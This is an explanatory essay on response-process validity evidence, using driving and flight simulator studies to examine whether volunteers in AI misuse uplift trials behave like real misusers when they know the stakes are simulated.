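# Response-process evidence, and how people behave when they know a scenario is simulated

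## What a response process is and how simulation can change it

In some trials, volunteers with almost no laboratory experience follow a harmless biology protocol that stands in for a dangerous one requiring some of the same skills. One group has an AI chatbot, and the other has a search engine but no chatbot. If the chatbot group does better, researchers take that as a sign of how the chatbot could help a misuser, a person who would use an AI system to cause serious harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial with 153 novices. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the results of such trials directly inform decisions about deploying AI systems and setting safety thresholds.

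The volunteer knows that her work will harm nobody. She has signed a consent form, she earns an hourly wage, and she can leave. Treating her result as a forecast assumes that these facts make little difference, and that she chooses her steps, questions the chatbot and copes with failure much as a misuser would. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a model argument that a developer could use to show that its system gives attackers no dangerous help with hacking, makes this assumption explicit. In it, the value of a human experiment depends partly on whether participants are as skilled and as determined as the attackers they represent.

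The assumption is older than chatbots. Driving researchers make it when they put people in simulators, as do medical schools when they examine students on imaginary patients.

### Why a score is not enough

A response process is what a person thinks and does in producing the behavior that a test records. The term comes from educational and psychological testing, where the standard reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, produced by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use. Under that definition, a test cannot be called valid without specifying the interpretation and use. A mathematics score might be a good reason to place a pupil in a course but not to promote her teacher.

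*Gathering Response Process Data for a Problem-Solving Measure through Whole-Class Think Alouds* (Bostic, Sondergeld and colleagues, 2021) lists five sources of evidence for an interpretation of a test score: test content, response processes, internal structure (how the questions relate to one another), relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Response-process evidence is evidence that people think and act during the test as the interpretation assumes. Suppose two pupils get every answer right on a test meant to measure mathematical reasoning, one by reasoning and the other by applying a memorized recipe that works only on these questions. Their scores are identical, so an examiner would have to look at how they worked to tell that only the first pupil's score reflects an ability to reason.

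Sometimes the process does not matter. The *Standards* allow for tests where several routes lead to the right answer and the only question is whether the person got there. Similarly, if the claim were about the laboratory volunteer herself, it would be enough to know whether she completed the protocol. But the claim is about someone else, working in secret and for other reasons, and her success applies to that person only if it came about in a way the two would share. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on simulation and other tests, treats this step from a test setting to real life as a separate inference that needs its own support.

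*Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) describes two studies that used this kind of evidence. Sireci and colleagues wanted to use a Massachusetts test to measure what adults in basic education knew of mathematics and reading. They considered whether people might instead be guessing without reading the questions, not seriously engaged, or running out of time, and used response times to reject all three explanations. Castillo and Padilla assumed that people who live alone and people who live with others go through the same mental steps when answering a questionnaire on family support, but interviews about how respondents arrived at their answers did not support this assumption. The second result is more worrying for anyone who tests one group to learn about another.

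Researchers seldom collect response-process evidence. The *Standards* first listed it as a separate source in 1999, and a 2007 review that Padilla and Benítez cite found such evidence in 1.8% of the validity papers it covered.

### Listening to people and logging what they do

Think-aloud is a method in which people say what they are thinking during a task (concurrent) or after it (retrospective). Bostic and colleagues used the concurrent kind with twelve third-graders. A researcher sat across from each child, explained the procedure, gave a practice problem, and then handed over word problems one at a time, speaking mainly when the child looked pensive and had gone quiet. This produces a record of people's reasons in their own words, which a score doesn't contain. The method assumes, as *Evaluating factors that impact scoring an open response situational judgment test* states, that the thoughts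 people voice are a valid reflection of the thoughts they use to do the task. It misses steps that are too fast or automatic to put into words. When Bostic and colleagues used think-aloud with whole classes, the children needed less encouragement to talk and reported feeling more comfortable than those alone with a researcher, though the two groups did about equally well on the problems. The setting therefore seems to have affected how readily the children talked more than how well they solved the problems. A volunteer in a misuse study has more reason than these children to choose her words carefully, because she is talking to the people who pay her.

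Process data are records of how a person did a task, such as response times, chat logs, screen recordings and keystrokes. Software can collect them from every participant throughout the task without interrupting anyone, but they don't include the person's reasons. Someone who pauses for forty seconds could be thinking hard or looking out of the window, and a chat log doesn't record that a user read an answer, disbelieved it and ignored it. Zumbo, Maddox and Care, in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, complain that researchers who work with logs now treat keystrokes and timings as the response process itself. They agree with colleagues who call such records "traces of processes", and they warn that the precision of digital records makes them look more objective than they are. Response times, for instance, may vary with disability and neurodiversity as well as with effort.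 Researchers therefore need to defend inferences from logs just as they would inferences from scores.

Researchers also have no agreed definition of the response process that these traces record. Some mean thoughts and strategies. Hubley and Zumbo's definition, quoted by Zumbo and colleagues, covers whatever underlies what people "do, think or feel", including emotions and motives. This wider definition is more useful for simulations, because a person who knows that a danger is unreal may go through every step correctly and still lack the fear or purpose that would have shaped those steps in a real situation.

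### What changes when people know

The most familiar effect of knowing that a scenario is simulated is that people may accept different risks when the bad outcome cannot happen. For example, a driver may take a bend in a simulator faster than she ever would beside a real ditch. *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* therefore counts fear of adverse events as part of a simulator's fidelity, along with motion and picture quality.

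A simulation may also change how hard people try. A student whose mark doesn't count may guess at the last ten questions, while a bonus or an attentive supervisor can make volunteers work harder than they would alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models add to chemical and biological risks, warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on how participants perform.

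Simulation can also change a response process through artifacts, which are features of the simulator or its scoring that have no counterpart in the real task and that people can exploit or adapt to. In capture-the-flag hacking exercises, for example, players score by finding a hidden string of characters. A player who happens to find the string in a carelessly placed file gets full marks without breaking in. This can happen without any cheating. With practice, people also learn to do whatever the simulator rewards.

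Last, participants may do what the researchers seem to want, which they infer from cues that psychologists call demand characteristics. A volunteer given a chatbot can guess that the researchers hope she will use it, and may keep asking it questions after it stops helping.

These changes can bias a result in either direction. A volunteer who gives up sooner than a misuser would makes the AI system look less dangerous than it is. But a volunteer who has no reason to hide can work in a well-lit room with equipment laid out for her, which makes the task look easier than it would be for a misuser. No fixed adjustment corrects for both. Low effort and exploited artifacts tend to show up in the process data, but a changed willingness to take risks is harder to detect because it may look like ordinary behavior until someone compares it with what people do when the risk is real.

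### Same values, or only the same differences

Driving researchers say a simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the real setting, and relative validity if the values differ but the differences between conditions have the same direction and order. *Beyond Basics*, a paper on how well simulators reproduce vehicle dynamics, illustrates relative validity with sober and drunk drivers. The numbers on the road and in the simulator may differ, as long as alcohol has a similar effect in both.

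*Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* describes a study in which researchers gave drivers a placebo or one of two doses of THC, a cannabis compound. They measured weaving as the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, in centimeters.

| | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 19.6 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Simulator | 20.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 |

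Weaving rises with the dose in both rows, which is relative validity. The values are also close, and the researchers took the lack of a significant difference between road and simulator as support for absolute validity. That test is lenient, because a small study can miss a real difference. Another measure from the same study, how strongly drivers responded to speed changes by a car ahead, clearly differed on placebo, at 1.22 on the road and 1.01 in the simulator. Because a simulator can be valid for some measures and not others, it makes little sense to ask whether it is valid without naming the behavior.

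*Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance* concludes that simulators in general have limited absolute validity, and *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* says relative validity is enough for many purposes. A study of whether a drug impairs driving, for example, can use values that are wrong as long as they are in the right order, but setting a legal limit requires accurate values.

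### Uplift, and why the tasks are harmless

Uplift is how much better people with an AI system perform than people without it. An uplift trial is an experiment that measures this difference by comparing a group with AI access to a group without. The field uses the word "uplift" more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* finds that the policy institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK government's AI safety institute reserves "uplift studies" for research on what bad actors might do, and OpenAI uses it for the improvement of one model over an earlier one.

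Random assignment deals with the most obvious objection, that the people who chose the chatbot were more capable to begin with. But everyone in both groups still knows that the exercise is simulated and harmless, so even a fair comparison between the groups only compares people who are not misusers.

How much this matters depends on what people do with the number. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it:

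$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. In a hypothetical trial, 10% of volunteers succeed without the chatbot and 20% with it, so U is 2. If misusers are more persistent and would succeed at twice those rates, 20% and 40%, the trial underestimates both rates but still gives the correct ratio. But persistence might mainly help those who have a chatbot, because a persistent user keeps rephrasing the question until something works. Misusers might then succeed at 10% and 60%. The trial would still have relative validity, since the chatbot helps in both populations, but it would give a ratio of 2 when the true ratio was 6. That is above 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues offer as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be designed to detect.

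They want such studies to be large enough to have a 95% chance of finding an effect of that size. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. After testing a protocol on volunteers, its researchers concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should aim to describe how AI systems change what people do. Such a description is effectively response-process evidence. It cannot replace a count of who succeeded, but it could help show whether the 80% who failed with the chatbot in the invented trial lacked the ability to go further or only lost patience.

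All these trials use stand-in tasks because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon or attack a power grid, and a study that succeeded in teaching them to do so would itself be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* calls the substitutes proxy tasks, meaning concrete tasks that researchers can feasibly run and on which performance correlates with the capability of concern. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the real task, and they propose to measure the distance between the two. Researchers would describe tasks along a common set of dimensions, compute how similar any two are, and trust a proxy only after it had predicted results on other, similar tasks, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variance in held-out data.

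That would be a real improvement on picking tasks by intuition, though a quarter is a modest threshold. But it measures only how tasks differ from one another. Researchers can check a proxy only against other safe tasks, with participants who know the tasks are safe, so the difference between volunteers and misusers remains.

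## Driving simulators and the speeds people choose when a crash cannot hurt

Driving researchers can copy a real road into a simulator and compare the speeds people choose in each, whereas researchers who run uplift trials cannot compare their volunteers with real misusers. Speed is useful to compare because drivers on an open road can go almost as fast as they like. They are held back mostly by the bends, the police and the thought of crashing, and the simulator removes all of these except the bends.

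### Eleven places on a road near Rome

Bella (2008), in *Driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads*, recorded speeds at eleven sites on a rural road near Rome. He reproduced the road in a fixed-base simulator, in which the driver's seat stays still while the picture moves, at CRISS, an Italian inter-university center for road safety. Forty people drove it. At nine sites, simulated and real speeds were close enough for Bella to claim absolute validity (the same values in both settings). At the other two, both on undemanding stretches, simulator drivers averaged at least 94 km/h, significantly faster than real traffic. Higuera de Frutos, Sáez Torner and Castro Malpica (2023), in *Validation of a driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads*, report that the gap across all the sites ranged from 1.06 to 11.95 km/h.

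Bella attributes the higher speeds in the simulator to a different perception of risk. A driver who takes a tight bend too fast will leave the road in the simulator too, so anyone trying to drive properly has to slow down in both settings. On an easy stretch, where the road itself doesn't limit speed, drivers slow down because a car might pull out or a tire might burst, and neither can hurt them in a simulator. If the absence of danger explains the higher speeds, people should drive faster in the simulator on easy stretches, which is what happened.

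Other simulator studies have found a similar pattern. Higuera de Frutos and colleagues describe a study by Llopis and colleagues in which average speeds in the simulator and on the road matched below 90 km/h, but above that people drove faster in the simulator. In another study, Bassani and colleagues found that the gap widened as speeds rose, and they also attributed it to risk perception.

Bella compared different people on the road and in the simulator. He measured the road speeds with a speed gun, according to *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed* (Knapper, Christoph and colleagues, 2015). The motorists on the road probably didn't know they were being measured, whereas the forty volunteers certainly did. If being watched makes people more careful, the gap in speeds understates the effect of removing the danger. "Risk" is also ambiguous here,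 because a simulator removes speeding fines as well as crashes, and we can't tell from speeds alone which of the two the volunteers had stopped worrying about.

### Fear, motion or a poor sense of speed

A fixed-base simulator also lacks the sideways pull that a driver feels in a bend, which is $v^2/r$, where $v$ is speed and $r$ is the radius of the bend. On the road near Madrid that Higuera de Frutos and colleagues studied, the average driver would have felt about 2.9 m/s² in the tightest bend and 0.5 m/s² in the gentlest. If people drive faster in simulators because they lack this warning, the difference from real driving should be largest in tight bends and close to zero in gentle ones. Bella found the reverse, as did Bittner and colleagues, whose study Knapper and colleagues summarize. In Bittner's study, simulator drivers entered easy curves faster than drivers on real roads did, and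 difficult curves more slowly.

The evidence on tight bends is less clear than this suggests. Higuera de Frutos and colleagues write that their drivers were also slower in the simulator than on the road in the tightest bend, but in their tables the median speed there is 76.75 km/h in the simulator and 74.00 km/h on the road. A lack of motion can also raise speeds without pushing them above real ones. In one steering scenario in *A comparison of fixed-base and moving-base driving simulators*, people drove faster without motion than with it, which brought them closer to real speeds.

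Poor speed perception is a stronger rival explanation. If a screen makes 100 km/h feel like 85, drivers will go too fast without meaning to, and the error should grow with speed. That would fit the results from Bella's two sites and those of Llopis and Bassani, because easy roads are also fast roads. A speedometer should correct the error for drivers who look at it, but Knapper and colleagues point out that a real car may be doing only 95 km/h when its speedometer reads 100, while their simulator recorded exactly the speed its speedometer showed. In their study, drivers averaged about 101 km/h on a real motorway and 104 in the simulator, and a 5% speedometer error would more than explain that gap. In town, they averaged about 45 km/h on real roads and 52 in the simulator, and the same error would explain only about a third of the difference.

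To separate fear from misperception, researchers could cover the speedometer and ask drivers how fast they are going. Drivers who have misjudged their speed would guess too low, while those who are speeding because they cannot be hurt would be about right. This response-process evidence would be inexpensive to collect, and without something like it, Bella's explanation is only the best fit to the pattern on bends. Errors in reproducing the road are a less likely cause of large gaps between simulated and real speeds. *Analysis of a Driving Simulator's Steering System* describes a comparison in which software chose the speed in both settings, and the virtual car typically went at most 1 km/h faster than the real one.

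### Why "no significant difference" proves little

The agreement Bella found at nine sites is open to the same doubt as the agreement in the THC study. In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two averages are equal and look for strong evidence that they are not. Groeger and Murphy warn in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* that a failure to find a difference may only reflect low statistical power, which can result from too few drivers or wide variation among them. If researchers treat such a failure as absolute validity, a simulator is more likely to qualify in a small study than in a large one.

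An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, $\Delta$, the largest difference that would not matter for the simulator's intended use. She then tries to reject both the claim that simulator drivers are slower by $\Delta$ or more and the claim that they are faster by $\Delta$ or more. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she may call the settings equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

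The Madrid study provides numbers to try this on. Higuera de Frutos and colleagues made a 3D model of a 13 km rural route, had 34 volunteers drive it in the racing game Assetto Corsa, and took 939 speed measurements on the real road with a laser. They found no significant difference between the medians at any of six curves. At the gentlest curve, after they had discarded two outliers, the figures were:

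| | Drivers | Mean speed (km/h) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 32 | 100.65 | 18.83 |
| Road | 167 | 97.11 | 16.25 |

The difference is 3.54 km/h, and its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{18.83^2}{32} + \frac{16.25^2}{167}} \approx 3.56$$

Dividing one by the other gives $t \approx 1.0$, nowhere near significance. Now suppose that a road engineer could tolerate an error of 5 km/h. The two equivalence tests are

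$$t_1 = \frac{3.54 + 5}{3.56} \approx 2.40 \qquad t_2 = \frac{3.54 - 5}{3.56} \approx -0.41$$

and each has to be more extreme than about 1.68. The first is, so she can rule out that simulator drivers are 5 km/h slower. The second isn't, so she cannot rule out that they are 5 km/h faster. The 90% interval runs from about −2.5 to +9.5 km/h. The data therefore show neither a difference nor equivalence.

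The study would have passed at this curve with a margin of 10 km/h, so researchers need to set the margin before they see the data. With a margin of 5 km/h, it could not have passed even if the two averages had been identical, because the interval extends 6 km/h on each side of the estimate. An 80% chance of showing equivalence between identical averages would have required roughly 265 simulator drivers, and few simulator studies are anywhere near that large.

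Average speeds in a simulator and on the road can also match even when drivers behave differently. The Madrid medians differed by less than 1 km/h on average across the six curves. But the 85th percentile, the speed that only the fastest 15% exceed, was 8.0 km/h higher in the simulator, and the 15th percentile was 4.9 km/h lower. In the tightest bend, the standard deviation was 19.6 km/h in the simulator and 8.5 km/h on the road. Perhaps some people raced because the simulator was a racing game, while others struggled with its controls. Road-safety researchers care most about the fastest drivers, and the simulator reproduced their speeds less accurately than the typical driver's. Misuse studies may have the same problem, because the people of interest are also unusual.

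### Better simulators are not reliably more valid

Wynne, Beanland and Salmon's *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* covers 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with on-road driving in a real vehicle. In about half, the simulator achieved absolute validity (the same values as on the road) or relative validity (only the same direction and order of differences). A third produced non-valid results. This count is only a rough guide because the studies measured different things, from average speed to the number of driving errors, and used different definitions of real-world driving. If many of them treated a non-significant difference as proof of agreement, the count also overstates how often simulators are valid.

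Wynne and colleagues then examined whether the more realistic simulators were the valid ones, hoping this would explain the mixed results. Instead it "further clouded" them, because the relationship between realism and validity was not straightforward. Groeger and Murphy's experiment is consistent with this. Thirty drivers used both a full-size car surrounded by screens and a three-monitor desktop version running the same software. They chose similar speeds in both, and their overall performance in the two correlated at 0.63.

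This is less surprising if Bella is right about risk, because a wider screen may improve a driver's sense of speed and a moving platform may help her brake, but neither makes a crash dangerous. *A systematic review of abnormal behaviour detection and analysis in driving simulators* (2025) still recommends high-fidelity equipment for experiments on unsafe driving. Researchers also accept simulators on evidence that has little to do with the behavior they study. *Lane departure on combined curves* uses a simulator at Tongji University with a complete car cab on a moving platform. It had passed three tests, which required at least 75% of participants to avoid simulator sickness, stop within two meters of a line, and judge the size of traffic signs to be realistic. A simulator could pass all three even if everyone drove 12 km/h too fast on an easy road.

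### The same direction and a different size

Relative validity leaves a lot open, as two studies that put the same drivers in both settings show.

Knapper and colleagues had sixteen people drive a route near The Hague twice on the road and twice in a simulator. In each setting, the drivers used a navigation system on one drive and a paper map on the other. Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler, in *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, tested a smartphone assistant that recommends a speed for reaching the next traffic light while it is green. Twenty people drove a road north of Munich and a simulated copy of it, with and without the assistant. The lights were coordinated in both cases. The researchers measured speeding as the share of the distance that people drove at more than 5 km/h over the limit.

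| Measure | Setting | First condition | Second condition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, navigation system then map (km/h) | Road | 44.98 | 47.47 | +2.49 |
| | Simulator | 48.32 | 49.04 | +0.72 |
| Distance speeding, without then with assistant | Road | 21.4% | 14.9% | −6.5 points |
| | Simulator | 40.0% | 22.7% | −17.3 points |
| Fuel, without then with assistant (liters per 100 km) | Road | 5.9 | 6.0 | +0.1 |
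| | Simulator | 7.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 |

The map made people drive faster in both settings, but the effect in the simulator was less than a third of the effect on the road. The assistant reduced speeding more than twice as much in the simulator as on the road, partly because simulator drivers were speeding more to begin with. The proportional reductions were closer, at 43% in the simulator and 30% on the road. The assistant also saved fuel in the simulator, but Krause and colleagues could not find a saving in real traffic.

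Some of these mismatches have little to do with danger. In the Munich simulator, the other cars stayed at fixed distances and never interacted with the driver, which may have made speeding easier. In Knapper and colleagues' road drives, two observers rode in the car, and their presence may have kept speeds down. Everyone also used the navigation system on the first road drive and the map on the second.

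The usual test of relative validity is a test for an interaction, which asks whether the effect of the condition depends on the setting. For the map it is a difference between two differences:

$$I = (49.04 - 48.32) - (47.47 - 44.98) = 0.72 - 2.49 = -1.77 \text{ km/h}$$

Since every driver experienced all four combinations, a researcher can calculate $I$ for each driver and test whether the average differs from zero. When different people drive in the two settings, she calculates each person's effect and compares the two groups. Triggs, Godley and Fildes (2002) used this second design, with 24 people in a real car and 20 in a simulator. Everyone drove over rumble strips at some sites and plain road at others.

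Knapper and colleagues found no significant interaction for the map ($F = 0.74$) and took this as evidence of relative validity. This is the same weak inference as before, now applied to an interaction, because it treats a nonsignificant result as evidence of agreement. They calculated $F$ from ranks, so converting it back to km/h is only approximate, but it implies a 95% interval for $I$ of roughly −6 to +3. That interval easily includes −2.49, the interaction we would see if the map had no effect in the simulator. Their phone-call results show how arbitrary the significance cutoff can be. They counted interactions for average speed with $p = 0.052$ and $p = 0.075$ as agreement, but one for variation in speed with $p = 0.049$ as a failure.

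The interaction test can also mislead in the opposite direction. It checks whether two effects are the same size, so a large study could find a significant interaction between effects of −17 and −6 points even though both are reductions. It makes more sense to establish the direction of the effect in each setting separately, then apply an equivalence test to $I$, with a margin for how much the sizes may differ. Uplift trials have the same structure, with AI access as the condition and volunteers or misusers as the setting. They can provide data only on volunteers, so nobody can calculate $I$.

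### Do people who speed in simulators speed on the road?

The comparisons so far have been between averages. A simulator could produce the wrong average every time and still be useful for identifying reckless drivers, as long as the same people take risks in it and on the road.

There is some evidence that simulators can show which drivers take more risks. Drivers who admit to more speeding on questionnaires tend to speed more in simulators, although answering a questionnaire has no real consequences either. *Tracking risk-taking behind the wheel*, a pilot study in a truck simulator, compared several indicators of risky driving and found that the most useful was the difference between a driver's highest and lowest speeds. This indicator was the most consistent (a reliability of 0.71) and, as expected, was related to the driver's history of traffic violations. The researchers argue that safe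 drivers adjust their speed to keep the task manageable, so changes in speed reveal more about risk-taking than speed alone. If that holds up in larger samples, it would extend relative validity to individuals, since the way a person changes her speed would carry over from the simulator to the road better than the speed itself.

Groeger and Murphy's results are more discouraging. Their thirty drivers also took a road test with a professional assessor, and the number of errors they made was almost unrelated to their overall performance in the desktop simulator ($r = 0.05$) or the full-size one ($r = 0.11$). Eleven drivers made dangerous faults that would have failed them, but they did no worse than the others in either simulator. With thirty people, a true correlation of 0.4 could still produce results like these. The drivers also knew they were being tested, so their errors may reflect their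 skill more than the risks they take when alone.

Krause and colleagues come closest to the question because they measured the same people's speeding on the road and in a simulator. When the assistant suggested a speed, the correlation between the two was 0.81. On quieter suburban streets it was 0.60. On the open highway without the assistant, it was 0.36 with coordinated lights and 0.31 without, neither of which is significant for twenty drivers. Krause and colleagues conclude that their simulator is suitable for testing driver assistance and slow suburban driving, but less so for learning how fast people drive on a highway when nothing influences them. The sample is too small to be sure that these correlations differ. If they do, the simulator was better at predicting who would follow advice than who would speed when left to choose.

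## Flight simulators and the difference an expected emergency makes

Pilots in a simulator, like drivers in one, are safe from a crash, but they also know that something is about to go wrong, which they don't expect on an ordinary flight. Airlines check their pilots regularly, and the rules require standardized scenarios, so an experienced pilot can often guess which failure is coming and roughly when.

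### The same emergency with and without warning

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots the same emergencies in familiar and unfamiliar forms. The events were a stall (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. All eighteen pilots responded correctly when the events unfolded as they do in training, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the events unfolded differently, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. The measures included response times, errors, altitude loss and the share of successful recoveries. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress,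 startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* reports that pilots took longer to respond to the surprising events and carried out the procedures less well.

Everyone did perfectly on the familiar versions, so those scores could not have predicted who would struggle later. It is less clear why pilots struggled, because the unfamiliar versions both surprised them and looked different. Even a calm pilot could fail to recognize a stall that doesn't begin the way her instructor's stalls do. Geven emphasized recognition, which he said pilots have to learn.

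In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put pilots through the same stall twice but changed what they expected. The twenty airline pilots, all men, had about 7,000 flying hours on average. Each first practiced recoveries in a moving simulator, using steps recommended by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To cause the stall, the software created a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds and secretly adjusted the controls to push the nose up.

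The researchers told each pilot that one of these stalls would happen when he crossed a landmark. To make the other a surprise, they falsely told him that the second half of the session would be about sensory illusions in flight, and they put questions about such illusions in a questionnaire to make this believable. Just as the surprise stall began, they asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, which took his eyes off the instruments. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

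The researchers then checked the simulator's records for four parts of a good recovery:

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it, expected stall | Pilots who did it, surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed the nose down before using strong roll or rudder | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Responded to stall warnings promptly and avoided new ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
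| Used the trim control to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, and none met more. The average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although some of that delay probably came from looking away. Every pilot still recovered without reaching a dangerous speed or losing a dramatic amount of altitude.

The pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 out of 10 for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one, so the deception worked. Their anxiety ratings were much closer, at 3.3 and 4.1, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute both times. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest difference in fear, but a large one seems unlikely. This suggests that a changed expectation was enough to disrupt the recovery.

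The pilots' comments afterward support this. One described having a different "mental image" of the coming task and having to switch. Others said that believing a new phase had started took them out of "performance mode". A surprised pilot has to work out what is happening before choosing a procedure, whereas a pilot who expects a stall has already done that thinking.

Some pilots also did poorly in the stall they expected, where only nine used the trim. Landman and colleagues accept that fully trained pilots might resist surprise better. Casner's results give some reason to doubt this, because his pilots had mastered the familiar versions of emergencies and still struggled with unfamiliar ones.

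### What a pilot proves by passing an announced check

To handle an emergency, a pilot has to recognize it and then respond correctly:

$$P(\text{correct response}) = P(\text{recognizes it in time}) \times P(\text{responds correctly} \mid \text{recognizes it})$$

Pilots who are told about an emergency in advance will recognize it with a probability close to 1, so an announced check mostly measures whether they respond correctly once they recognize it. In Landman's experiment, 80% of pilots pushed the nose down first when they expected the stall, compared with 30% when they didn't. If surprise had affected only recognition, about 38% of pilots would have recognized the unexpected stall in time (0.30 ÷ 0.80). Surprise probably affected both recognition and response, but someone who saw only the announced test would have had no reason to suspect a problem with either.

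An announced check is therefore better treated as an upper limit on a pilot's performance than as a forecast of it. A pilot who fails one is unlikely to do better without warning. If she passes, she has shown that she knows the procedure and can carry it out, but an airline would need a different test to learn whether she will notice when she needs it. Casner advised varying the emergencies and sometimes taking pilots by surprise, although examiners would find it harder to compare pilots who faced different surprises.

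Even Landman's surprised pilots knew they were in a simulator and had just spent the session recovering from one upset after another. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* included more scenarios designed to surprise than to startle, because surprising enough pilots was expected to be difficult. The gap between an announced emergency and a real one may be larger than any simulator experiment can show. In 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled unexpectedly and crashed near Buffalo. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* recounts that the crew pulled back on the controls, overriding an automatic safety system. Sixteen of Landman's twenty pilots first did the opposite when they had warning. The crash shows that trained pilots can make this mistake, although a single case can't establish how often they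 do.

### Heart rates in the simulator and in the air

Pilots may be less afraid in a simulator as well as less surprised, and their bodies might show it. Researchers have looked for differences from real flight in the level of arousal, such as the average heart rate over a flight, and in its pattern, meaning how the heart rate rises and falls between takeoff and landing. A simulator that reproduced the pattern but not the level would have relative validity without absolute validity.

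The evidence is mixed on whether heart rate is as high in a simulator as in real flight. In *Comparison of Cardiac Activity and Subjective Measures*, ten pilots flew standard circuits in a small airplane and in a virtual-reality version of it. Their heart rates averaged 20 beats per minute higher in the real airplane and varied less from beat to beat. But in *A comparative study of psychophysiological reactions during simulator and real flight*, Veltman (2002) found similar heart and breathing rates during selection tests in a simulator and an aircraft.

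The selection tests may explain some of the disagreement, because they gave Veltman's participants a reason to work hard in the simulator. Perhaps one real consequence can make up for the absence of another, at least for heart rate. The two studies also used different equipment and flying tasks, so this is only a guess. It would be easy to test by telling half of a group of pilots that their simulator results count.

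Veltman also measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. The simulator did not affect cortisol levels, but they were much higher after the real flight. Veltman thought the most likely cause was the G-forces of real flight, which press a pilot into the seat during tight maneuvers, though fear could also explain the rise. A centrifuge can produce those forces on the ground, and if cortisol rose as much there as in the air, the fear explanation would be much weaker.

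Compared with their rate at rest, people blinked less often in the simulator and much more often in the aircraft, partly because they moved their eyes more in real flight. So although their heart rates were similar in both settings, they differed in how they looked around, which is part of how a pilot flies.

Heart rate can also follow a different pattern in simulated and real flight even when the average is similar. In a comparison of real and simulated jet-trainer flights, average heart rates did not differ significantly, but heart rates fell just after takeoff in the simulator and stayed up in the jet. In a study of eleven student pilots, heart rates in the simulator began to rise before supposedly unexpected engine failures and rejected takeoffs, and the students seem to have been bracing for them. In the aircraft, the rise had more to do with managing the event itself.

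Experience also affects how well a simulator reproduces the arousal of real flight. Among military pilots practicing air-to-air refueling, those who were new to it scored 8.4 on a scale of bodily arousal in the air and 7.1 in the simulator. Proficient pilots scored 8.5 in the air and 8.8 in the simulator, so the simulator was at least as arousing for them as flying. If that result is general, simulators understate arousal most for people who are new to a task, as volunteers in uplift trials usually are.

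None of these measurements can establish that people think the same way in both settings. In Landman's experiment, heart rates rose equally in two conditions in which the pilots behaved very differently. Mental effort, physical work and fear can also all make a heart beat faster, and a recording doesn't show which one did. Hospitals that train staff on mannequins face the same difficulty when they measure stress.

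### Flying on into bad weather

Almost every pilot in a stall wants to do the same thing, but a pilot deciding whether to fly on into bad weather may knowingly accept danger to reach her destination. The weather decision is therefore a better test of whether people take the same risks in a simulator, where they cannot be hurt, as they do in real flight.

Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare (2002) studied this decision in pilots flying by sight, who must stay clear of cloud. The pilots flew a simulated cross-country trip on which the weather worsened early for some and later for others, and the researchers recorded how far they continued before diverting. Pilots who met the weather early continued further and judged it more optimistically than those who met it late. If people became more reluctant to give up as they invested more in a trip, the late group should have continued further. More experienced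 pilots diverted sooner. The researchers concluded that pilots fly into bad weather at least partly because they misjudge it, and that growing investment in the trip was not the explanation here.

The conclusion about misjudgment is fairly safe. Neither group was in real danger, so the lack of danger cannot by itself explain why they differed, and the optimistic estimates are response-process evidence for how the difference arose. The conclusion about investment is weaker. A real pilot may have reasons to press on, such as waiting passengers, a meeting to attend or a rented airplane to return. The experiment removed most of these reasons, so it is a poor test of how much they matter.

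It would help to know how often pilots take the same risk in real flight, but a matched comparison is hard to imagine. Bella could measure real speeds near Rome because motorists were driving that road anyway, but nobody can ethically send pilots toward real cloud to see who turns back. Accident records are a poor substitute because they leave out pilots who flew on and landed safely.

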